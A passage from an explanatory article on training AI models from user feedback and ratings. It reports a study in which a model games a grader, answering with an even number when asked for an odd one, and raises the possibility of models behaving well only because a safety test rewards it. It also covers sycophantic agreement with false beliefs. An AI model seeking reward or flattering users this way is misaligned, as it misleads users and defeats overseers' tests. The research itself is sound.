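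*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains a stray note that a grader rewards even ones. The late version answers 4. These experiments used an automatic grader, so they are not evidence about training on user approval. They suggest that replacing user approval with another signal removes the users' biases but not the model's incentive to work out what earns a high score. Such a model could also behave well in a safety test because it expects the test to reward good behaviour.

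### What users notice

Han and colleagues argue that the judgments of paid raters, who follow a developer's guidelines, may not reflect what ordinary users want. Even when explaining what went wrong with GPT-4o, OpenAI said that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means there was a problem.

Some users who wrote to Meta's social chatbot in Hindi got replies in English. The reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages, so it was unlikely to flag the problem. The team found failures in real conversations, trained the chatbot on corrected examples and collected new ratings to fix the reward model. On a set of difficult cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

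Users' messages are valuable even without a signal of approval. In one A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared a model trained on prompts from conversations with its latest version to one trained on prompts from older versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% greater engagement depth, probably because they exposed the current model's weaknesses. In the GPT-4o case, two days of wider use, including user feedback, helped reveal what pre-launch tests had missed.

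Most of these use feedback to find failures, which puts less pressure on the signal than training a model to maximise it. Someone can read a conversation that got a thumbs-down, work out what went wrong and check the fix in another way. Using approval only to choose between candidate answers puts an intermediate amount of pressure on the signal, but can still have a large effect. If each answer has a 30% chance of agreeing with a false belief, and agreement always scores higher, the top-scoring of four answers will agree 76% of the time.

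Complaints also miss the errors that users don't notice, so experts would have to check a sample of the answers that users liked.
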